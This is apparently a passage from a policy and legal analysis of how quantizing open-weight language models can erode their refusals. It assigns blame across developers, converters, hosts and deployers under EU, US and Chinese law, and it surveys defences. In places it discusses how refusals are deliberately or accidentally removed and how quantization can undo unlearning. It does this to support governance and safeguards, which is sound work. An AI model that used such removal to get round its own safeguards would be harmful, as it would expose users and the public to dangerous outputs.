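Tech Against Terrorism also wants obligations to apply along the whole supply chain, from developers to model repositories, infrastructure companies and inference providers. It asks developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. It thinks inference providers are well placed to check on customers who run models with refusals removed at scale. The organisation is mainly worried about deliberate removal. Developers could check for accidental loss much more easily, by testing a few common quantized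 formats.

At least one developer of open models has endorsed testing of this kind. Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3, co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the social enterprise Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework includes quantization among the changes that a developer's worst-case analysis should cover. It also says that adapters, hosts and deployers need their own safety processes, because the developer's controls don't transfer with the weights. But it treats responsibility as unsettled when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes after its release.

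Giving everyone a duty could recreate the problem of many hands. One answer is to make one party primarily responsible. Reed and colleagues, who write about regulated businesses, would keep primary responsibility with the business that uses the AI and add duties for those who shaped the risk earlier. They argue that putting the whole burden on one party would be unfair because it would have to answer for things it couldn't know or control.

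The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, wants regulators to require mechanisms for passing critical information along AI supply chains. For a quantized model, the developer could publish its refusal tests, the converter could rerun them and post the results, and deployers could report failures to both. Each would then have less basis for claiming not to know that the model refuses less.

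### Should people who modify models have direct duties?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's foundation model, including its weights. This broad definition appears to include converters.

Imposing duties directly on modifiers would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would also know what is expected of them, and even a simple registration rule would show regulators who is changing which models.

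The main objection to regulating downstream developers is that there are thousands of them, ranging from individuals to multinationals. Compliance costs would burden small developers most, and they might give up or ignore the rules. Many downstream developers may also damage safeguards without noticing, or know too little about the original model to assess their changes.

Converters who quantize a model have less reason to plead ignorance of the risks than people who make some other modifications. Williams and colleagues note that people who have a model's weights may be better placed to find and reduce risks than those who customise a closed model through a company's service. A converter has both the original and the quantized copy, and can give them the same harmful prompts and compare the replies.

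Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to plan for downstream changes. If serious risks remain, they suggest duties for a small group of modifiers. These duties would apply only if regulation already covered the original model and the modifier either knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk. An explicit warning from the developer could count as such a reason.

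A hobbyist who unknowingly published a build of a small model with weakened refusals would probably have no duties under this proposal. That may be sensible for a scheme aimed at severe risks, but if only knowledge triggered a duty, converters would have a reason not to test. The simplest remedy is to expect converters to test a build's refusals or at least label it as untested, which even a hobbyist could do.

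Williams and colleagues also consider treating the computing used in a modification as one sign of risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that removing a model's guardrails can take so little computing that the change would fall below any threshold for a significant modification. Ordinary quantization also takes little computing, so such a threshold would miss most converters.

### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

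In July 2026, the public argument was mostly about whether to restrict open models at all. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft led the effort and the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

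The signatories argue that open models widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They accept that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. They want protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

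Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Amodei instead supported tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejected the letter's claims about safety and defence. He fears that in biology, for example, a model could help someone make a virus quickly while a defence could take years, and he wants tests to settle such questions.

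Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objected that greater scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. The letter's signatories include Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Red Hat and Unsloth, which publish quantized ones. OpenAI, which had joined Anthropic in warning about powerful open models, later signed the letter.

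Neither proposal makes anyone responsible for checking a quantized build. The signatories don't say who should test modified versions. Amodei's tests would happen before release, so they would miss a build that a hobbyist made afterwards, unless the developer had to test quantized copies too. They would also cover only highly capable models, but most of the measured drops in refusals are in small ones.

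### A hobbyist, a firm and a chatbot

Suppose a developer releases a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests in its tests. A hobbyist makes a 4-bit build, checks that it still writes well and publishes it. The build refuses only 30% of the same requests, but nobody has measured this. A firm downloads it from a host and puts it in a public chatbot without testing it. A user then asks the chatbot how to seriously injure someone, and it gives instructions.

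The table gives a rough judgement of how much blame each party deserves for the harmful answer in this basic case and in three variations.

| Actor | Basic case | Developer gave a clear warning | Converter knew and kept quiet | User would have found a stripped model anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Converter | Some | More | A great deal | Some |
| Host | Little | Little | Little | Little |
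| Deployer | A great deal | Even more | Slightly less | A great deal |
| User who means harm | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal | A great deal |

In the basic case, the firm chose the build, opened it to the public and expected to gain from it. It could have found the problem by testing a few dozen harmful prompts, since a model that refuses only 30% of them will fail almost any such test, and it could have added a filter. The hobbyist's carelessness doesn't excuse the firm, because a business shouldn't assume that an unpaid stranger has tested the product it offers.

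The hobbyist caused the drop in refusals but had no particular reason to expect one so large. The hobbyist's fault was publishing the build without saying that its refusals were untested. The developer was even less at fault because it tested its own release properly, but it could easily have foreseen 4-bit copies and tested one. The host had little reason to suspect this file among so many, but it would have reason as soon as someone reported it.

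A user who wants to injure someone is responsible for asking and is chiefly to blame for any attack that follows. But it would be cruel to treat a person in crisis who asks for ways to hurt themselves mainly as a wrongdoer, and the firm's failure to protect them would look worse.

### If the developer had warned about quantization

A warning matters because it changes what the others know. If the developer warned that 4-bit builds might refuse less and supplied a test for this, the hobbyist could no longer say the risk was obscure. The firm would also deserve more blame, provided the warning reached it.

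Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version, and a safety warning could disappear in the same way. If a hobbyist converted a model and left out the warning, some of the blame would move from the firm that deployed it to the hobbyist. The firm should still have looked up the original model, which would have taken a few minutes.

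The more useful a developer's warning is, the more it excuses the developer. A converter learns almost nothing from a statement that modifications may affect performance. If the developer has found severe losses in a popular format and knows of a setting that prevents them, it must say so clearly. Giving only a vague warning in that case might deserve more blame than not knowing about the problem.

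### If the converter knew about the loss

The hobbyist's responsibility would increase most if they had tested the build, seen the refusal rate fall to 30% and published it without disclosing the drop. They would then have exposed other people to a risk that they understood and could easily have disclosed. Under the test proposed by Williams and colleagues, this might count as knowingly altering a model's safeguards, if regulation covered the original model.

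The firm would be slightly less to blame, especially if the hobbyist had claimed that the build behaved just like the original. But the firm would still have relied on a stranger's word when it could have checked.

Disclosure shifts responsibility from the converter to the deployer. If the hobbyist had written at the top of the page that the build refused only 30% of harmful requests and was unfit for public use, nearly all of their blame would pass to a firm that used it anyway. The same notice would also help people who want a compliant model find one, but they can already find stripped models easily, so the benefit to careful deployers probably outweighs this risk.

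The hobbyist might also learn of the loss only after publishing. They couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, but they could correct the description or withdraw the file. If they did neither, they would be knowingly choosing to leave it unchanged.

### If the user would have found a stripped model anyway

The firm might argue that its chatbot made no difference, because this user would have responded to a refusal by downloading a model stripped of its safety training. If so, better testing would not have kept the instructions from them, and someone who judges actions only by their results could conclude that the firm's carelessness did no harm in this case.

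The trouble with this defence is that several suppliers could use it at once. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, enough to do the damage alone. Suppose people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. Neither factory could have prevented the damage if the other released its pollutant, so neither is responsible, even if both do. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap and consider the definition inadequate for group decisions.

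The firm and the maker of the stripped model are in much the same position as the factories. If each could escape blame by pointing to the other, nobody would be responsible for supplying the instructions, and the excuse would get stronger as more people supplied them.

In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the idea that people are to blame only for what they could have avoided. In his examples, a person does something wrong for their own reasons, unaware that someone else is ready to force them to do it if they hesitate. The person couldn't have avoided the act but still seems blameworthy.

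The firm's defence also depends on which users would have looked for another model after a refusal, and the firm couldn't have known that when it launched the chatbot. It offered the model to everyone, including people who would have stopped at a refusal.

The availability of stripped models doesn't excuse the firm for skipping a quick test, or the developer or converter for their own omissions. It certainly doesn't excuse the user, whose willingness to look elsewhere only shows how determined they were. It does affect how much effort anyone should have to put into prevention, because a precaution that stops 10 harmful answers is worth less than one that stops 90. A two-hour test is easy to justify in either case, but it would probably be unreasonable to demand months of work from a hobbyist to stop only 10.

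## What does the law require of each?

Neither EU nor US law specifically requires a converter to check whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for models on the original developer. Those duties can pass to someone who modifies a model if the modification uses enough computing, but quantization falls short of that threshold by a factor of tens of millions. A firm that offers the quantized model to the public faces more legal risk, mainly from liability law, which lets injured people claim compensation.

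### Developers under the AI Act

The AI Act separates models from the systems that people build around them, such as chatbots. The *provider* of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, according to the current text of the Act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Someone can be a provider wherever they are based, even if they give the model away.

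Special rules apply to *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number:

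training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

About two of the six operations come from running the text through the model, and the other four from working out how to adjust the weights. These are the results for models trained on 15 trillion tokens:

| Parameters | Training operations | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.0 × 10²² | Just below the general-purpose threshold |
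| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give firms that build on the model information about its abilities and limits
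- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Providers of open-source models don't have the first two duties, and those outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, let anyone use, change and share the model, and not charge for it. Licences that allow only research or require very large services to get separate permission don't qualify.

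None of the four duties requires making a model refuse harmful requests. A developer who releases an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model under an open-source licence can therefore comply with the Act's rules for models without testing refusals at any precision.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that level. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

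These duties last for the model's whole life. The Commission mentions quantization as one way of developing a model, and treats any version made by or for the provider as the same model. The developer of a systemic-risk model therefore can't leave its own 4-bit build out of its risk assessment by calling it a different product.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, ask providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A recall would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

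Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which appear in many of the audits of quantized builds. It does not cover OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released three days after the cut-off.

### Quantization and the one-third threshold

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become its provider. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

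Quantization isn't remotely close. Take an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

A typical calibration set for GPTQ or AWQ might contain 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in all. The software only runs this text through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter per token:

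- calibration: 2 × 8 billion × 262,144 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

The threshold is about 57 million times the compute used for calibration. If P is the number of parameters, a third of the original training compute is 2 × P × training tokens, and calibration takes 2 × P × calibration tokens. P cancels out, so the ratio is 15 trillion ÷ 262,144 for both an 8-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter one.

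GPTQ needs further arithmetic to choose the rounded values, but even if that made the total a thousand times larger, the threshold would still be 57,000 times higher. Plain rounding without calibration text needs less computing. Quantization-aware training needs more, but a converter would have to train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If a converter doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original took, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, about 8 million times as many as the calibration pass uses.

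The Commission chose the one-third threshold because it expects a modification that large to change a model significantly. It concedes that few modifications reach this level today. But a modification that uses little computing can also greatly affect refusals, as Chen and colleagues showed with ten training examples. The threshold also misses the deliberate removal of refusals, because that too can take little computing.

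The one-third compute threshold is only a guide, so a converter who stays below it might still become a provider by changing a model significantly in some other way. For an ordinary small model, though, a loss of refusals doesn't clearly affect generality or capabilities, and systemic risk isn't relevant. The case for treating the converter as a provider is stronger with a systemic-risk model, since weaker refusals could increase the very danger its developer had to assess. However, the European Commission states in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the only one it specifies is crossing the one-third threshold. Neither the FAQ nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

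A converter who became a provider would have duties only for the modification itself, according to the Commission, and would mainly have to document the method and any new data. The converter would have to assess and reduce risks only for a systemic-risk model. The Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a hobbyist might have none of these duties.

### Builds that nobody has to document

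*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an article by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for a modified model below the threshold. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though it didn't modify the model. There may be an exception if the modifier releases the modified model under its own name or trademark, a principle from general EU product rules.

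It isn't obvious how that exception would apply to quantized models. A converter's page usually shows both the converter's account name and the developer's name for the model, so someone could reasonably see the quantized model as the converter's product or as a copy of the developer's.

Making the original developer responsible is difficult in practice because the Act does not require a converter to tell the developer anything. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require anyone who modifies a model to report the changes, let the developer inspect them and repay any resulting fines. This could work for a model licensed to a few businesses. For an open model, such terms could restrict the freedom to modify it, and the developer could then lose the open-source exemption, though the Commission allows some proportionate safety restrictions.

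The gap is even wider for most quantized builds. If the original is an open-source model without systemic risk, its developer has no technical documentation to update. There is still a training summary, but it covers the training content, so a firm couldn't use it to find out how often the 4-bit copy refuses.

The host isn't the provider either. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider. The Act's definition of a "distributor" covers those who supply AI systems, so it doesn't obviously include a site that stores bare models. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosts to let people report illegal content and protects hosts that remove it promptly once they know about it, but a low refusal rate doesn't by itself make a model file illegal.

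### Firms that put a build into a product

Under the Act, a firm that builds a chatbot around a quantized model and offers it under its own name is the provider of an AI system. The term "deployer" applies only to someone who uses a system professionally, such as a shop that rents the finished chatbot. The same firm can be both a provider and a deployer.

The duties for an ordinary chatbot are light. The provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers and deployers must also take steps to help their staff understand AI, although lawmakers weakened this duty in July 2026 and no longer require a sufficient level of knowledge.

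Much stricter rules will apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers will have to manage risks, test the system and make it accurate and robust. A firm that used a quantized model in such a system would have to show that the complete system met these standards, and tests of the original model wouldn't be enough if the quantized one behaved differently. The same July amendments delayed these rules until December 2027 for most uses, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A customer-service bot would not normally fall under them.

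The Act comes closest to regulating refusals in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by releasing a system for that purpose, or by releasing one without reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and repeatable without significant technical changes.

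*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the European Union's ban, lists "refusal training" among possible safeguards in its preamble. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match current best practice and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A firm that quantized an image-generating model and never rechecked its safeguards would struggle to show that they meet this standard. The usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to this ban, though lawmakers accept that what a provider can reasonably do about misuse depends on how it releases the system.

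The ban has little effect on the builds in the audits, which produce text. A deployer doesn't break it merely by using a system with poor safeguards for a lawful purpose. Still, the ban is a useful precedent because it makes the legality of releasing a system depend partly on whether its safeguards work. Lawmakers haven't extended this approach to text that helps someone build a weapon or injure another person.

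The Commission's AI Office supervises a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions. A firm that uses somebody else's model answers mostly to national authorities. It can also complain to the AI Office if it believes the model's provider has broken the rules, for example by withholding information it had a duty to supply.

### The new EU product liability rules

The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. They will usually seek it under national law, including the national versions of the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into their own law.

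Transposition matters because an injured person generally can't rely on a directive alone to sue a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. Builds that reached the market before the deadline remain under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software.

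The new Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use.

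A bare file of weights is much less clearly software in this sense than a complete chatbot is. The Directive excludes pure information, such as the content of an e-book, and weights can be seen as just a list of numbers. But a court would probably not treat them like a book, because they also determine how a program behaves.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a free build would normally be exempt. A company that publishes free builds to attract customers for its paid services might not be, since supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge.

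The exemption doesn't protect a firm that puts the hobbyist's file into a commercial product. According to the Directive's preamble, the manufacturer of the final product can be liable for a defect in the free component, while the person who made the component is not. In the earlier example of a hobbyist, a firm and an untested chatbot, the firm would therefore face the claim alone, unless the developer had supplied its model commercially.

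A converter working commercially can become liable as a manufacturer by making a *substantial modification*. If product-safety rules set a threshold for this, that threshold applies. If not, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment.
2. It alters the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

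A build whose refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 30% plausibly meets the second condition, but the first is harder to meet. If the developer's risk assessment covered quantization, as the framework that Z.AI co-wrote recommends, the developer foresaw the change. The converter may then not count as a manufacturer, and liability might stay with the developer. A careful developer could therefore end up with more liability for other people's builds than one that never considered them, which could discourage thorough risk assessment. The developer could argue that it foresaw quantization in general but not a conversion this bad.

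Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. If the one-third threshold were the only test, ordinary quantization would never meet it. But they propose a hybrid test that also depends on whether a modification creates or increases a risk. Under that test, a converter could become responsible for a badly damaged build however little computing it took. Their ranking of modifications, from custom prompts to distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), does not include quantization.

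A test based on consequences is harder to apply than a computing threshold. Anyone can check the threshold in a minute, but a converter would have to test each build's refusals just to find out which rules applied. That testing seems reasonable to require of a commercial converter.

Even if a chatbot is defective and someone counts as its manufacturer, a victim may not win. Suppose the chatbot tells a user how to injure someone, and the user does it. Under the Directive, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability on the grounds that the user also contributed to the damage, but the victim still has to show that the chatbot's answer helped to cause the injury. If the user is the one injured, a court can reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault, though it might hesitate to do so with a person in crisis.

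### Negligence in the United States

No general federal law in the United States covers liability for AI, so most claims would rely on state law. The main claim is *negligence*, for which a victim normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

A firm that offers a chatbot to the public probably owes its users some duty of care. It is much less clear whether a hobbyist who uploads a free model file owes any duty to a stranger injured by a user of someone else's service that runs it. Courts consider, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was. A warning from the developer, or a test showing that the converted model refuses less, would make it harder for a converter to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

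A defendant may also argue that the user's crime was the real cause of the harm. Courts often accept this argument when the crime was deliberate, but generally not when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Refusals exist partly to stop people from using a model for crimes, so the argument would be weak for a firm that carelessly deployed a build without working refusals.

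Some courts have also begun to apply product liability to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind a chatbot app he used. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker. This early ruling doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, a victim could argue that a quantized model is a defective component.

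Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't avoid liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" appears to cover converters, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they didn't cause it.

### Proving that lost refusals caused the harm

Causation may be the hardest part of a claim against a converter. The victim usually has to show a probability above 50% that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The loss of refusals made the difference only if the original model would have refused the request and the user wouldn't have obtained an equivalent answer elsewhere.

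Let r₀ be the original model's refusal rate and r₁ the build's. If the build answers every request that the original answered, plus some more, the chance that the original would have refused a request that the build answered is

(r₀ − r₁) ÷ (1 − r₁)

Multiplying this by 1 − s gives a rough probability that the outcome depended on the loss of refusals. Here s is again the share of refused users who would switch to a stripped model, and its values are invented.

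| Refusal rate, original → build | Original would have refused | Loss made the difference, s = 0.2 | Loss made the difference, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 30% | 93% | 74% | 46% |
| 90% → 80% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

With these numbers, a victim relying on averages alone could win only against the converter of the badly damaged build, and only if few users would have switched. A moderate loss of refusals could contribute to many injuries without any single victim being able to prove it.

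Victims can often get better evidence than averages. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can reproduce a harmful output and see whether it came from the original model or the modification. This test works well for quantized models because the original weights are usually still available. An expert could give both versions the same conversation many times and compare how often each refuses. The expert would need the exact prompt and settings, which may be in a firm's logs but missing from a home user's computer.

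The second condition depends on the individual user. Search history showing that the user had already downloaded a stripped model would weaken the claim, while evidence that they acted on impulse would strengthen it. The availability of stripped models is a poor moral excuse for a careless firm, but it could defeat a claim for compensation in court.

In a claim against the firm, the victim can argue that a reasonable firm would have added a filter or chosen another model, and that either would have blocked the answer. This argument doesn't depend on quantization, so the firm would gain little from showing that the original model might also have complied.

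### Does platform immunity cover model files?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. A site that hosts a converter's model file can argue that the file is such information, as a comment or a video would be. This argument looks strong if a victim sues the site only for storing the file and letting people download it.

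A host's protection under Section 230 gets weaker as the host does more. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a negligence claim over Snapchat's speed filter to proceed because the claim concerned the company's own design rather than users' posts. A host that runs an automatic quantization tool might face a similar argument, since it helps create the file. A host that recommends a build as safe for children would be making its own statement. Courts have not settled how either argument applies to model weights.

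An inference provider or chatbot firm has less reason to expect immunity under Section 230, because its own system writes the answer. The law does not shield anyone from liability for information they helped create, though a defendant could argue that the user's prompt or the training data supplied the content. Section 230 also does not prevent federal criminal prosecutions.

### State and federal rules for AI

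California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

These laws are unlikely to affect most quantized builds. By the earlier formula, even the 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need almost three times as much training computing to reach California's threshold, and the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 140 times as much. Both laws also focus on those who train the largest models, not hobbyists who compress them.

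Another California law, SB 243, could matter more to a deployer. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship, to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. It excludes bots that only provide customer service. People injured by a violation can sue. An operator who switched to a cheaper 4-bit build without checking how it handled conversations about these topics could undermine its protocol.

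The federal government has set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, following an executive order in June 2026, but it apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign against possible restrictions on Chinese open models, run by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think this is a reason to exempt them from the tests that closed models face.

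MacCarthy rejects the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a copy without safeguards. He answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example through fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is imperfect because a company can monitor or stop fine-tuning on its own servers. His conclusion is more convincing for ordinary users who never try to remove safeguards and who depend on whatever refusals their copy still has.

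MacCarthy would also ban open models that fail mandatory tests, and enforce the ban through hosts and cloud companies. He accepts that some people would still obtain a banned model's weights, but expects the ban to make the model much less attractive to ordinary businesses. Hosts would then need to recognise quantized copies of the model, which have different file contents from the original and may have a different name.

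A review that included open models would leave the same gap as the tests Amodei proposed, because a converter could still publish an untested build afterwards.

Congress hasn't made any such review mandatory. If it required review only for frontier AI, the law would probably do little about a hobbyist's copy of a small model.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed continuing duties on developers after a model's release. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that developers of open frontier models couldn't have met these duties, because nobody can update or monitor copies that other people hold. They want lawmakers to consider separately who controls each component, such as the weights, the standing instructions and the application. For a quantized chatbot, that approach would suggest giving the converter a duty over the file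 and the firm a duty over the finished product.

### A refusal rate in Chinese rules

China regulates public AI services more than model files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI cover both open and closed models and emphasize content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that builds such a service on a quantized model is responsible for the service's output.

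Chinese rules are also unusually specific about refusals. A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, describes how companies should assess a service before offering it to the public. They must keep at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another 500 it shouldn't. In sample tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Many of the questions concern political content that would be legal to discuss elsewhere.

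The method would suit quantized models whatever the questions cover, because it tests the service people will use and detects both lost refusals and over-refusal. If an original model refused 97% of the first group and its 4-bit build refused 87%, the company couldn't rely on the original's result. The rule still doesn't cover someone who converts a model and publishes the file but runs no public service.

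### Duties by actor

The table entries apply to an open model without systemic risk unless otherwise noted. The EU column combines the AI Act with the product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026.

| Actor | European Union | United States | Must test a build's refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Copyright policy and training summary; risk assessment for systemic-risk models; liability for defects if it supplies the model commercially | Reasonable care; reporting duties for the largest models in some states | Only, in effect, for its own builds of systemic-risk models in the EU |
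| Converter | Usually none under the AI Act; possible liability for a substantial modification made commercially | Possibly reasonable care | No express duty |
| Host | Must handle reports of illegal content; isn't the provider of other people's models | Probably immune for files that others upload | No |
| Deployer | Must disclose that users are dealing with AI and mark its output; stricter rules for high-risk systems; liability for defects, including those in free components | Reasonable care; self-harm protocol for companion chatbots in California | No general duty, but skipping the test increases the risk of liability |
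| User | No AI Act duties for purely personal use; criminal law still applies | Criminal law and liability for harm they cause | No |

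## What can developers, converters and hosts do?

Developers can train models to keep refusing after their weights are rounded, and converters can round the weights in ways that preserve refusals. Both approaches have worked in small models with fairly little computation, but neither stops people from removing refusals on purpose. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a better defence against deliberate removal, at least in biology. Hosts probably have the most influence through the build they offer first, because people can easily move a banned file to another site.

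### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model that never learned how to make a weapon can't explain how to make one, even if it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems, reports that filtering the training text can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats. Filtering also makes the model harder to teach later from a few examples.

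One of the survey's main examples is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). Its multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien also co-wrote the survey, so its favourable view of this work isn't fully independent.

When dangerous documents are rare, it is hard to filter them out without also losing harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest removes 950 dangerous documents, misses 50 and discards 19,980 harmless ones.

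OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, but the survey describes that filter as ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why one filter works and another doesn't. The survey suggests that filtering out a whole scientific field gives lasting protection, while filtering out a narrow topic or toxic language does not. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a developer can't remove what attackers need without also removing what defenders need. A developer may also discover that a filter is faulty only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

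Developers can instead try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but quantization can undo this. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the information that unlearning was meant to remove. A likely reason is that unlearning often changes weights by less than one rounding step. With a step of 0.020, for instance, moving a weight from 0.137 to 0.133 makes no difference after quantization, since both round to 0.140. Filtering doesn't have this weakness, because the model has no hidden knowledge for rounding to bring back.

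### Training refusals to withstand rounding

Ordinary training improves a model's replies for one exact set of weights. Quantization then changes every weight slightly, and the model hasn't been trained to refuse with the changed weights. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *zeroth-order optimization*, a training method that tests the model with its weights already altered.

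The software picks a random direction v, shifts all the chosen weights a small distance β along it, and measures the loss, a number that rises as the model's replies get further from the safe examples. It then does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two results:

estimated slope = (loss at θ + βv − loss at θ − βv) ÷ 2β

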